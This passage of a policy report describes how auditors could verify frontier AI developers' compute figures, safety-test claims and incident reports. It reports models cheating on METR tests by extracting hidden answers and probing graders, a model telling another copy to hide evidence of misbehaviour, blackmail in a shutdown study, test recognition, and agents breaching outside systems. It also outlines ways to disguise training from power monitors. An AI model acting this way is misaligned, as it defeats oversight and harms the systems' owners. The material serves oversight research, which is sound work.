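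Whether the failed run counts could decide a closer case. If D's reinforcement learning had taken only 0.5 × 10^25 operations, D's total would be 9.5 × 10^25 without the failed run and 1.04 × 10^26 with it.

Safety tests are excluded for good reason, since a developer near the threshold might run fewer of them if they counted. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that counting rules should not discourage developers from reducing risks. It also warns that developers could game the rules. For example, D could call some of its training "evaluation". An auditor can look for this by checking whether a supposed test produced weights that D kept.

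For each row, D should list the jobs it covers, who classified them and which rule that person relied on. A later auditor who disagrees about failed runs can then move one number instead of starting again. D should also keep the unexplained row visible, because it would have been enough to change the answer if the counted items had come to 9.8 × 10^25. That row is only 2 percent of D's total, and some of it may come from the computers whose logs for 3 to 5 May are missing.

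### The EU's counting rules

The Commission's guidelines are more detailed than the state laws, and they address an omission that a developer could easily make in good faith. If a developer trains a model on synthetic data (text that another model, or an earlier version of the same one, generated for training), it must count the computing power used to generate the data, unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes text that the developer discarded, so if D generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing power used to generate all 100.

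Leaving out the computing power used to generate training samples can make the reported total much too low. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If a team generates 100 one-token samples and trains on ten of them, generation takes about 200 operations per parameter and training takes 60. A team that counted only the training would report less than a quarter of the total. Reinforcement learning also involves generating many answers, so the auditor should ask whether D's figure of 2 × 10^25 includes that generation.

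Developers who build on an existing model's weights must include the compute that went into those weights. They may leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller one learns to imitate. Every operation counts equally, regardless of number format.

Developers may use either formula if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate computing power before training ends.

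A margin of 30 percent is reasonable for a model far from the threshold, but it would be too loose for D in the United States. A 30 percent margin around 9 × 10^25 runs from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26, which includes the 10^26 threshold. The state laws don't specify a margin. A state regulator that adopted the European one could ask for a full reconciliation whenever the upper end exceeds 10^26, which would happen at any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^25.

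### Records that D did not write

Both formulas rely on numbers from D. The auditor needs other records to test them, and each has a characteristic error:

| Record | What it gives | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to tasks | Which job had which chips, and for how long | It logs reserved time, not operations. D's staff may be able to edit it or start jobs outside it |
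| Cloud invoice | Chip-hours that D bought from an outside company | It can include idle time, and it covers one supplier |
| Chip inventory | The most D's own chips could have done | It leaves out rented chips and includes broken ones |
| Electricity meter | Energy the building used | It includes cooling and other tenants, and energy doesn't convert neatly into operations |

The auditor can start with time, which is easier to measure than operations. D's 50,000 chips had 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days. The auditor can trace from the list of chips to the scheduler's records by checking that the entries for training, testing, serving customers, repairs and idling add up to that total.

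The electricity meter then provides a rough check. Suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, uses 1.3 kilowatts when busy and 30 percent of that when idle. If all the chips were busy for 90 days, the meter would show about 140,000 megawatt-hours. If they trained for 52 days and sat idle for the other 38, it would show about 99,000. D could not easily keep the chips busy for all 90 days and claim they had been idle for 38. But if D claimed that the chips spent those 38 days answering customers' questions, the meter reading might be much the same as if they had been training.

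Cloud records have a similar limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes how much computing a customer used from what it was for. The same chips could have done one large training run or several small ones. A customer could also start a run with one supplier and continue it with another, so that neither sees enough to report. The paper suggests looking at the rate of use as well as the total, since a customer who rents 50,000 chips at once is worth asking about even if the contract is short.

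An auditor or regulator also needs the right to see these records. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives outside auditors access to everything reasonably necessary for their work, but a developer whose largest reported model took 9 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to hire one. The audit therefore misses the companies most likely to have undercounted. A state could fix this by requiring a reconciliation from any developer within, say, 30 percent of the threshold. The Commission is better placed because it can demand information from any provider of a general-purpose model.

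### Re-running part of the training

Researchers have proposed ways to check the figure that rely less on a company's records. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early and influential plan with three parts. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it arrived at those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a hidden stock.

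Suppose D has 1,000 snapshots from its original run. An inspector picks two neighbouring snapshots, loads the earlier one, repeats the training steps that D recorded between them, and checks whether the result matches the later one. Repeating this segment, a thousandth of the run, takes 9 × 10^22 operations, or about two and a half days on 1,000 chips like D's. This is practical for a few segments but not for hundreds.

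Her result will rarely match D's exactly. Chips add numbers in varying orders and round each sum, so small differences build up. She has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest developer could try to hide changes within it.

The inspector tests a declared run by repeating segments of it. To find a run that D left out, the inspector tries to match each snapshot on the chips to a declared run. A snapshot that matches none is evidence of undeclared training, but only if D could not tamper with the software that saved it.

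The same approach can test which data D used, and how much. D records a digest of each batch of data as it trains. When the inspector repeats a segment, she checks that each batch D gives her matches its recorded digest. If she can trust the list of batches, she can count their tokens, including repeats, to get the figure for the first formula without relying on D's summary.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more ambitious design, which pairs every AI chip with a secure processor. The processor would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, recording the number of operations used to produce it and perhaps digests of the data. Adding up the receipts back to the model's random starting point would give the total number of operations. This design comes closest to measuring training compute directly, and would make most of D's reconciliation unnecessary.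 However, it would require suitable hardware throughout the data centre, and the paper acknowledges that it would need detailed tracking to avoid counting the same work twice.

### Watching the cables

Other proposals put the measuring equipment outside the chips. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues suggest attaching tamper-evident taps to the network connections of every chip or server. The taps would log random samples of the data going in and out. An inspector would repeat some of the calculations to check that the chips had run only the declared code.

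*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to the whole data centre. A device on every cable to the outside world would take a digest of everything that passes, and the inspector would receive only the digests. She could later pick some at random and require D to send the original data to a secure facility, which would repeat the computation and check whether the output matched.

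She would not have to check much of the traffic. If D had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one misreported record, however much data the centre handles.

Nobody has yet demonstrated this design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design assumes that inspectors physically monitor the building to rule out hidden connections. Even then, D could still train in secret, because the device is meant only to stop D from getting the results out. It would be harder to catch D if it undercounted the computing power used for a model it had openly declared, because the traffic would look legitimate.

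### Watching the power supply

Power measurement is further along than the network proposals and has been tested on real chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200, an AI chip, and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software could tell training from ordinary use of a model and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models new to it. When they tried to disguise training as ordinary use, their main test caught only 48 to 88 percent of one kind of disguised training, but a second test raised this to at least 98 percent.

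In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the supply current of one H200 GPU during declared work and flagged anything that didn't match, rather than teaching software to recognise training. On the test day, his monitor caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

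The results are impressive, but the model had only 168 million parameters, about one three-thousandth of D's. The method also depends on honest initial recordings. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 he used to set the alarm's threshold, the monitor missed every part of one hidden run and gave no sign that anything was wrong. An inspector would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor by hiding training herself.

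Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, asked whether one power meter for a whole building could replace a probe on each of 50,000 chips. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. In simulations, software that tracked this rhythm detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

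The most effective way to hide training was to vary the amount of work in each cycle drastically. This hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute readings, but the software still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a day. In small experiments, training a model to the same standard this way took 93 to 267 percent more computing power, so D would have to use far more computing power to conceal its use.

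All the power data in that study were simulated, so nobody yet knows how well the method works in a real data centre. Other machines whose power use follows a similar pattern could also trigger it. Neither kind of power monitor counts operations, but either could help investigate D's missing 38 days by testing the claim that the chips were serving customers. If monitoring showed that the chips were training on 88 of the 90 days, D would have to explain what they were training.

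## Checking reports of safety tests

Developer D also claims that its model passed its safety tests, but "passed" has no fixed meaning. In a test of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack, the model passes if it can't do the task. A developer can therefore get a pass by testing badly, for example by giving the model too little time or the wrong tools.

Before an auditor can check the claim, D has to split it into parts that she can compare with records:

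| Question | What D might answer | What "passed" could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Which model? | The weights saved on 3 June, without the filters that block dangerous requests | D tested an earlier or weaker version |
| Which tests? | All 40 in the plan, of which D completed 31 | D picked tests it expected the model to pass |
| Under what conditions? | With a code editor, web search and up to 5 million tokens a task | The model lacked tools that a criminal would have |
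| How many attempts? | Twenty at each task | D tried once and stopped |
| How did D score them? | It counted refusals and cheating separately | D chose the scoring rule that gave the best result |
| What was the pass mark? | Success in fewer than 10 percent of attempts | D set the mark after seeing the results |
| Is this the model on sale? | The weights are the same, but D changed a filter on 20 June | Customers use something D never tested |

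Published reports seldom answer all of these questions. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company withheld bad results.

### Attempts, tools and time

Suppose D's model gives a dangerous answer 5 percent of the time. If D asks once, the model has a 95 percent chance of passing, but if D asks 20 times, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 64 percent.

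The tools a model is given during a test matter as much as the number of attempts. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests how well AI models work on their own by estimating their 50 percent time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour is expected to succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when run with METR's own scaffold, the program that passes a model its tools and instructions. With OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimate fell below an hour, although METR could not run it on exactly the same tasks. A company that wanted the model to look harmless could have truthfully reported only the lower estimate.

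Selecting results afterwards pushes the number the other way. METR calculated a time horizon for a hypothetical model that matched the best-performing model on each task. The result was about 10 hours, which METR considered far too high because this method favors whichever model got lucky. D could do the reverse by running a dangerous-capability test several times and reporting the lowest score.

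### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it cheated more than any other public model METR had tested with its usual scaffold. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to mark its work.

METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

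| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's reported success rate. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing three times and getting the right answer by cheating five times. Its success rate is 20 percent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 40 percent if the tester discards those attempts, and 70 percent if the tester counts cheating as success.

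None of the three rules is obviously right. Cheating doesn't show whether a model could do the task honestly. Discarding the attempts, though it seems fair, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. And a model that breaks into the marking system has demonstrated a skill that matters for safety, even if the test wasn't meant to measure it.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

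The choice of scoring rule mattered much less seven months earlier, when counting cheating as success raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. A regulator that approved a scoring rule then would have had little warning that the choice of rule could soon change the result by a factor of more than 20.

If METR had published only "11.3 hours", the number would have been accurate and would have put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. D should therefore report how many attempts ended in honest success, failure, cheating and refusal, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

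### Lodging the plan before the tests

The first control is a test plan that D lodges with the regulator before testing starts. In the plan, D should answer every question in the first table as fully as it can, including how it will score cheating and when it may stop a test early. If D wants to keep the plan confidential, it can lodge only a digest and show the plan to the auditor later.

The plan should also cover faulty tasks, because it is hard to remove them fairly once the results are in. METR reviewed tasks that an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed and found seven with problems, such as unclear instructions. Leaving them out raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the original figure as its main result and called the exercise "highly biased", because it had looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed. The plan could require D to check every task,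 or a random selection, for faults before anyone sees the scores.

Lodged plans would also discourage alarming results that rest on weak evidence. In a July 2025 report, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, criticised studies of whether models scheme against their users. Many of these studies relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions, according to passages quoted in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one well-known study, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional man who was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail, and the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, described closing off the model's other options one by one.

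The result is still useful, because it shows what a model can do when it has few alternatives. But a reader can't judge how likely blackmail is without knowing how many scenarios the team tried first. A plan can allow this kind of exploration as long as D lists unplanned tests separately, with the number of variations it tried.

D must submit its plan early but sign the attestation only once it has results. In May, D can honestly state what it intends to do, but it has no results to attest to. The plan has to come first because its purpose is to stop D from choosing tests or scoring rules after seeing which ones give the best result.

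Although a timestamp is too weak for the signature, it is enough for the plan, because the regulator only needs to know that D wrote the plan before the tests.

If D needs to change the plan, for example because a new kind of attack becomes known in June, it can file an amendment stating the date, the reason and which results its staff had already seen. An amendment made the day after a bad result needs much more explanation than one made before any results.

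### Keeping a log of every run

Even with a test plan, a developer could run a test six times and report only the fifth run. To prevent this, the developer needs software that creates a log entry whenever a test starts, before anyone knows the result. The entry records the test's number, the model, the settings and the time. When the run ends, the software adds the model's full output, the tools it used, its score and the reason for stopping. If someone abandons a run, the opening entry remains.

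Each entry should also contain the digest of the previous one. If D sends the regulator the latest digest each day, it can't delete or change an old entry without detection. D could still run a test on a machine without the logging software, but an auditor can look for such runs in the computing records used to check the training figure.

Neither the staff nor the model must be able to access the software. GPT-5.6 Sol found hidden files that would improve its score, so a similar model might also find and edit a log kept on the same machine.

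Full logs let an auditor re-score a test without access to the model. METR could compare three ways of treating cheating only because it had a record of each attempt. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system that reviewed the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 detected many cases of cheating. A log that contains only final answers would omit this evidence.

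Some logs will contain instructions for making weapons or breaking into computers. D can encrypt those entries, let the auditor read them on D's premises, and still include their digests in the chain.

### Identifying the model

D's log must show exactly which model produced each answer. A name such as "D-5" isn't enough, because developers often adjust a model without renaming it. D can instead record a digest of the file that contains the weights. D's model has 5 × 10^11 parameters, so at 16 bits per parameter the file would be about a terabyte. An ordinary server can calculate its digest in less than an hour.

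Customers use the weights together with other parts that companies add, such as hidden instructions, filters that block dangerous questions, and tools like web search. Companies may also compress the weights to make the model cheaper to run, which changes the digest and some of the answers. D should list all these parts, with a digest of each, for both the version it tested and the version on sale. The auditor can then see what changed and ask D to repeat the tests that the change could affect.

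OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 illustrates the problem. In six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI responded that it had fixed the fault and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they had verified. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test the final version. OpenAI may well have been right, though the public had only the company's account of the new safeguards.

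Safety reports sometimes rely on an assessment of a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic also tested Opus 5 and found no new concerning traits. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work, but an auditor checking the conclusion has to examine the Fable 5 assessment as well. If Anthropic later revised that assessment, the case for Opus 5 would need revision too.

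A review should also identify which version of a report it covers. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March. When METR published its reviews, the public report did not yet include the March changes. METR explained this clearly and promised a new review if the final text differed in important ways. Without such an explanation, readers could think that a reviewer had approved a document it had never seen. Including the reviewed version's digest in the review would prevent this.

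A digest doesn't help an evaluator who can reach the model only over the internet, because she can't see which weights produced the answers she gets from D's servers. She can send the same questions to the tested version and the version on sale and compare the answers, which should catch a large difference but may miss a small one.

### Repeating tests and keeping some secret

The auditor can start re-performance with little effort by scoring a sample of logged answers herself, which catches arithmetic errors and generous marking. She then reruns some of the tests on the model with the matching digest.

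An auditor who repeats a developer's test will not get exactly the same results, because most models choose their words partly at random. If the developer reports 2 dangerous answers in 100 attempts and the auditor gets 5, chance could easily explain the difference. If the auditor gets 20, there is another cause. The developer may have used different settings or left out runs.

Re-performance is harder when the evidence isn't a test. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed this argument and did not think the report adequately supported it. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes the survey's sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions, and cites earlier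 research showing that people give unreliable answers to such surveys. An auditor who repeated the survey with the same people might get the same answers and learn nothing about the risk.

Repeating D's tests also can't reveal whether D trained the model to pass them. D might do this by accident, if the test questions leaked onto the web and into its training data. D might also deliberately train the model to refuse 200 known questions about nerve agents, leaving it able to answer a new one. The auditor therefore needs questions that D has never seen.

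Once the auditor sends a secret question to D's servers, D can record it, so she should assume that she can use each question only once. She could ask D for a copy of the model instead, but few companies would give an outsider weights worth billions of dollars.

### Running a test that neither side can see

Secure hardware offers a way out of this. Some processors can set aside a locked area, called an enclave, whose memory the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor can also sign a digest of the software running inside, using a key that never leaves the chip. (Engineers call this an attestation too, although no person vouches for anything. "Receipt" avoids the confusion.)

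*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to test a model privately. The auditor and the developer first check the receipt to confirm that the enclave is running the agreed software. The developer then sends the weights and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave runs the test, produces a single overall result, and signs a new receipt containing that result and the digests of the model, test code and questions. It publishes this receipt in a public log.

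The method can also link the tested model to the one on sale. If D serves customers from an enclave, the enclave checks that the weights match the digest in the public log before it answers. Each customer can then get a receipt showing that the answer came from the tested model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests: multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic conversations. They used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit the available memory.

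| | Enclave on ordinary processors | The same processors, no enclave | AI chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens a second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but the figure calculated from its own prices is about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches ordinary processors without an enclave. Most of the expense comes from using ordinary processors, and the paper estimates that AI chips with enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

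Speed is a bigger obstacle for the tests that regulators care about most. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task. At 1.84 tokens a second, an attempt that used all 32 million would take about 200 days.

D's model also has about 60 times as many parameters as the one in the prototype. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would take up 250 gigabytes, more than a single AI chip of that generation could hold. Schnabl and colleagues reported that enclaves could not yet span several AI chips. Compressing the model further would make it easier to fit, but would also make it less like the one on sale. Compression accounts for some of the gap between 51.4 and 58.9 percent accuracy, though the two versions also handled different lengths of text.

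Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have also found several ways to attack enclaves. The parties can repeat the test on hardware from different makers and decide which receipt to believe, but then a single broken enclave could expose the weights or the questions.

A receipt proves that a particular test gave a particular result, but not that D ran the test only once. If D controls the machine, D could cut the connection whenever a bad result is about to reach the log, then run the test again. The regulator could prevent this by issuing a numbered permit before each run and treating a permit without a result as a failure that D has to explain.

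### Proof without special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would let D prove the same thing without an enclave. D publishes a digest of its secret weights. It then turns the model's calculation of an answer into a huge set of equations that hold only if weights with that digest produced that answer. It uses these equations to create a short proof that anyone can check without seeing the weights. If D had changed the answer or used different weights, the proof would almost certainly fail.

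This removes the need to trust a chip maker, because the guarantee comes from mathematics. However, Schnabl and colleagues describe the approach as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented zkLLM, which could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, 500 test questions would take about five days even if each needed only one proof, and D's model is nearly 40 times larger.

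For now, D could use zero-knowledge proofs to spot-check a few answers from a small model. Enclaves are closer to practical for whole tests. Neither method can show that the test was good or that D gave the model the right tools.

### What outside evaluators take on trust

Outside evaluators still depend on the developer for facts they can't observe. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's progress report, OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

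METR gave more detail in its next OpenAI evaluation. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company's assurances included these:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning.
- It had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve the model's performance drastically.
- It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's main results.
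- It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

METR published these as summaries and stated plainly that it had not verified them. It assumed that they were true.

These assumptions matter. If OpenAI had a tool that doubled the model's performance and didn't share it, METR's time horizon estimate would be much too low, however carefully METR ran its tests. An auditor with enough access could check some of the assurances, for example by reading the training code to see what it rewarded. "No known evidence" is harder to check, because it covers what everyone at the company knows. D would have to ask its research teams and record who answered.

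The published table attributes the assurances to OpenAI, not to a named person. A regulator could improve on this by requiring a sub-certification for each assurance. The head of training would sign the statement about hidden reasoning, and the head of evaluations would sign the one about tools. Each would sign after the tests, because a tool that didn't exist in May might exist by July.

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire, raw reasoning, information about internal incidents, the final model, and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warned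 readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Giving outside evaluators more access doesn't always let the public check more. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that heavy redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help rivals go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's acknowledgement that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

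Both concerns are reasonable. A regulator could receive the full version under the same confidentiality rules as an incident report.

### Models released without a report

Developers have released some models with no safety report to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, a short document on the model and its safety, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no safety report. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and xAI published a model card in August.

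These cases came before California's law took effect, but companies could still give similar replies. A developer could argue that an "experimental" version was released for testing and is not yet in use, or that a model falls below the computing threshold. To assess the second claim, the regulator would have to go back to the figure for training compute.

The regulator can find missing reports by using price lists and technical documentation to list every model a developer offers to customers, then looking for a report on each. A developer that believes a model is exempt should have to file a one-line reason, which the regulator can challenge.

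Outside testing can also be missing from a report that arrives on time. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing the model, although Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. D's report should name the evaluators who normally test D's models and state whether each had access to this model, so that readers notice when an evaluator is missing.

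### Models that recognise a test

D could follow every step above and still publish a misleading report, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell a test from real use, even when it doesn't say so. He agrees with Anthropic that this is not yet distorting the results much, but predicts that later models will get better at spotting tests and mention it less.

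METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. The incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence of bad behaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught these attempts, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

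A clean test result is hard to interpret, because a model that never cheats in 1,000 attempts may be honest or may detect that it is being tested. Keeping the questions secret doesn't solve this, because a model can recognise an artificial situation without having seen the question before.

An auditor can make the test look more like ordinary work, for instance by using real code instead of a tidy exercise. She can also compare how the model behaves in tests with a sample of its work in D's own offices, where it may have less reason to suspect a test. If it deletes files without permission in one of every 1,000 real jobs but never in tests, the test results are a poor guide to how it behaves in real work.

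D's report should state the share of attempts in which the model mentioned a test and whether it behaved differently in them. A low share is only weak reassurance, since Opus 4.6 could recognise tests without mentioning them. D's head of testing can truthfully attest that the model gave no dangerous answers under the stated conditions, but not that it would give none to a customer.

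## Checking incident reports and claims of no incident

Developer D also claims that no critical incident occurred. An incident that never happened leaves no records, so an auditor has to check this claim by looking for records that would contradict it.

A company that reports no incidents may have had none, had one that nobody noticed, or had one that its staff noticed and didn't report. A regulator who receives no report can't tell which. A signed statement that no incidents occurred helps a little, because someone has at least considered the question, but a person who noticed no incident will sign it in good faith even if one occurred.

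That could easily have happened at OpenAI in 2026. In June, one of its internal models got into non-public parts of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI didn't find out until August. If a rule had required the company to declare in July whether its models had entered any Australian government system without permission that spring, an honest officer could have signed "none" and been wrong. By late August, OpenAI knew about the breach but hadn't yet told Australia. (Whether the breach met any US state's definition of a critical safety incident is a separate question.)

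Hospitals have the same problem, and inspectors can measure it by comparing incident reports with patients' medical records. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, used doctors' reviews of those records to identify harm caused by hospital care. The hospitals' own incident systems contained about 14 percent of these events. Staff had not considered most of the others reportable.

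The 14 percent figure doesn't apply to AI companies, whose systems log far more than a hospital ward does. But their staff also have to decide which odd events count as incidents, so the reason behind the figure may well apply to them.

### How long companies took in 2026

An Australian minister released documents that give an unusually exact timeline of the Medicare case. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time.

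| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | OpenAI's model enters the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the site offline | 88 |
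| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears about it | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email after agent breached health* counts 84 days to the email instead of 83 because it starts from 18 June, which was presumably still the date in California.

A reporting deadline would not have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't know there was anything to report. It found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of test and training runs, which it began doing after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Without that incident, it might have found the breach much later or not at all.

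A deadline could have shortened only the next 29 days. OpenAI said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

A month of checking still did not settle all the facts. On 10 September, OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. Services Australia repeated this in a briefing for its minister eight days later. But IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's later statement, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have meant different things by the word, or it may have learned more in between. Either way, Australia would have lost little if OpenAI had reported the breach in August and said it was still working out what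 the model had taken.

The rest of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public report security weaknesses. Staff checked it once a day, and it attracts hoaxes. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. A regulator can avoid this kind of delay by staffing a dedicated channel at all hours and sending a timestamped receipt. A company that has no receipt after a few hours should have to telephone.

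Other disclosures in 2026 were also slow. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in late July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an OpenAI model that uploaded a file to the internet in October 2025 to cite it as a source. OpenAI made this public in September 2026, about 11 months later.

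These delays are probably shorter than the true average because they come only from incidents that companies eventually disclosed and exclude any that are still secret.

OpenAI published the October case with five others and rules for future disclosures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* uses "misalignment" to mean, roughly, that a model acted against its instructions, goals or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the company decides whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI set no timetable for larger investigations.

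Cases that affect outsiders go on this last track, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of them as soon as possible. Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the Hugging Face break-in would have been one of these cases. So OpenAI has no deadline for telling the people who most urgently need to know. Wanting to fix a security hole before announcing it is an understandable reason to delay the public notice, but it doesn't justify delaying a private notice to the victim.

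### When the clock starts

The three state laws set different deadlines and, more importantly, start counting from different moments. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident. New York gives it 72 hours. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher that sets out the law's wording, that period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois also gives 72 hours, but the General Assembly's text counts from reasonable belief and doesn't mention a determination.

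Suppose an alert on 1 June suggests that D's model has deceived its developer to get around monitoring. By 3 June, D's engineers have enough logs to reasonably believe that this was a critical safety incident. A committee at D formally classifies it as one on 22 June.

| Rule | Clock starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 3 June | 6 June |
| New York, if the earlier of its two triggers applies | 3 June | 6 June |
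| New York, if only a determination counted | 22 June | 25 June |
| California | 1, 3 or 22 June, depending on what "discovering" means | 16 June, 18 June or 7 July |

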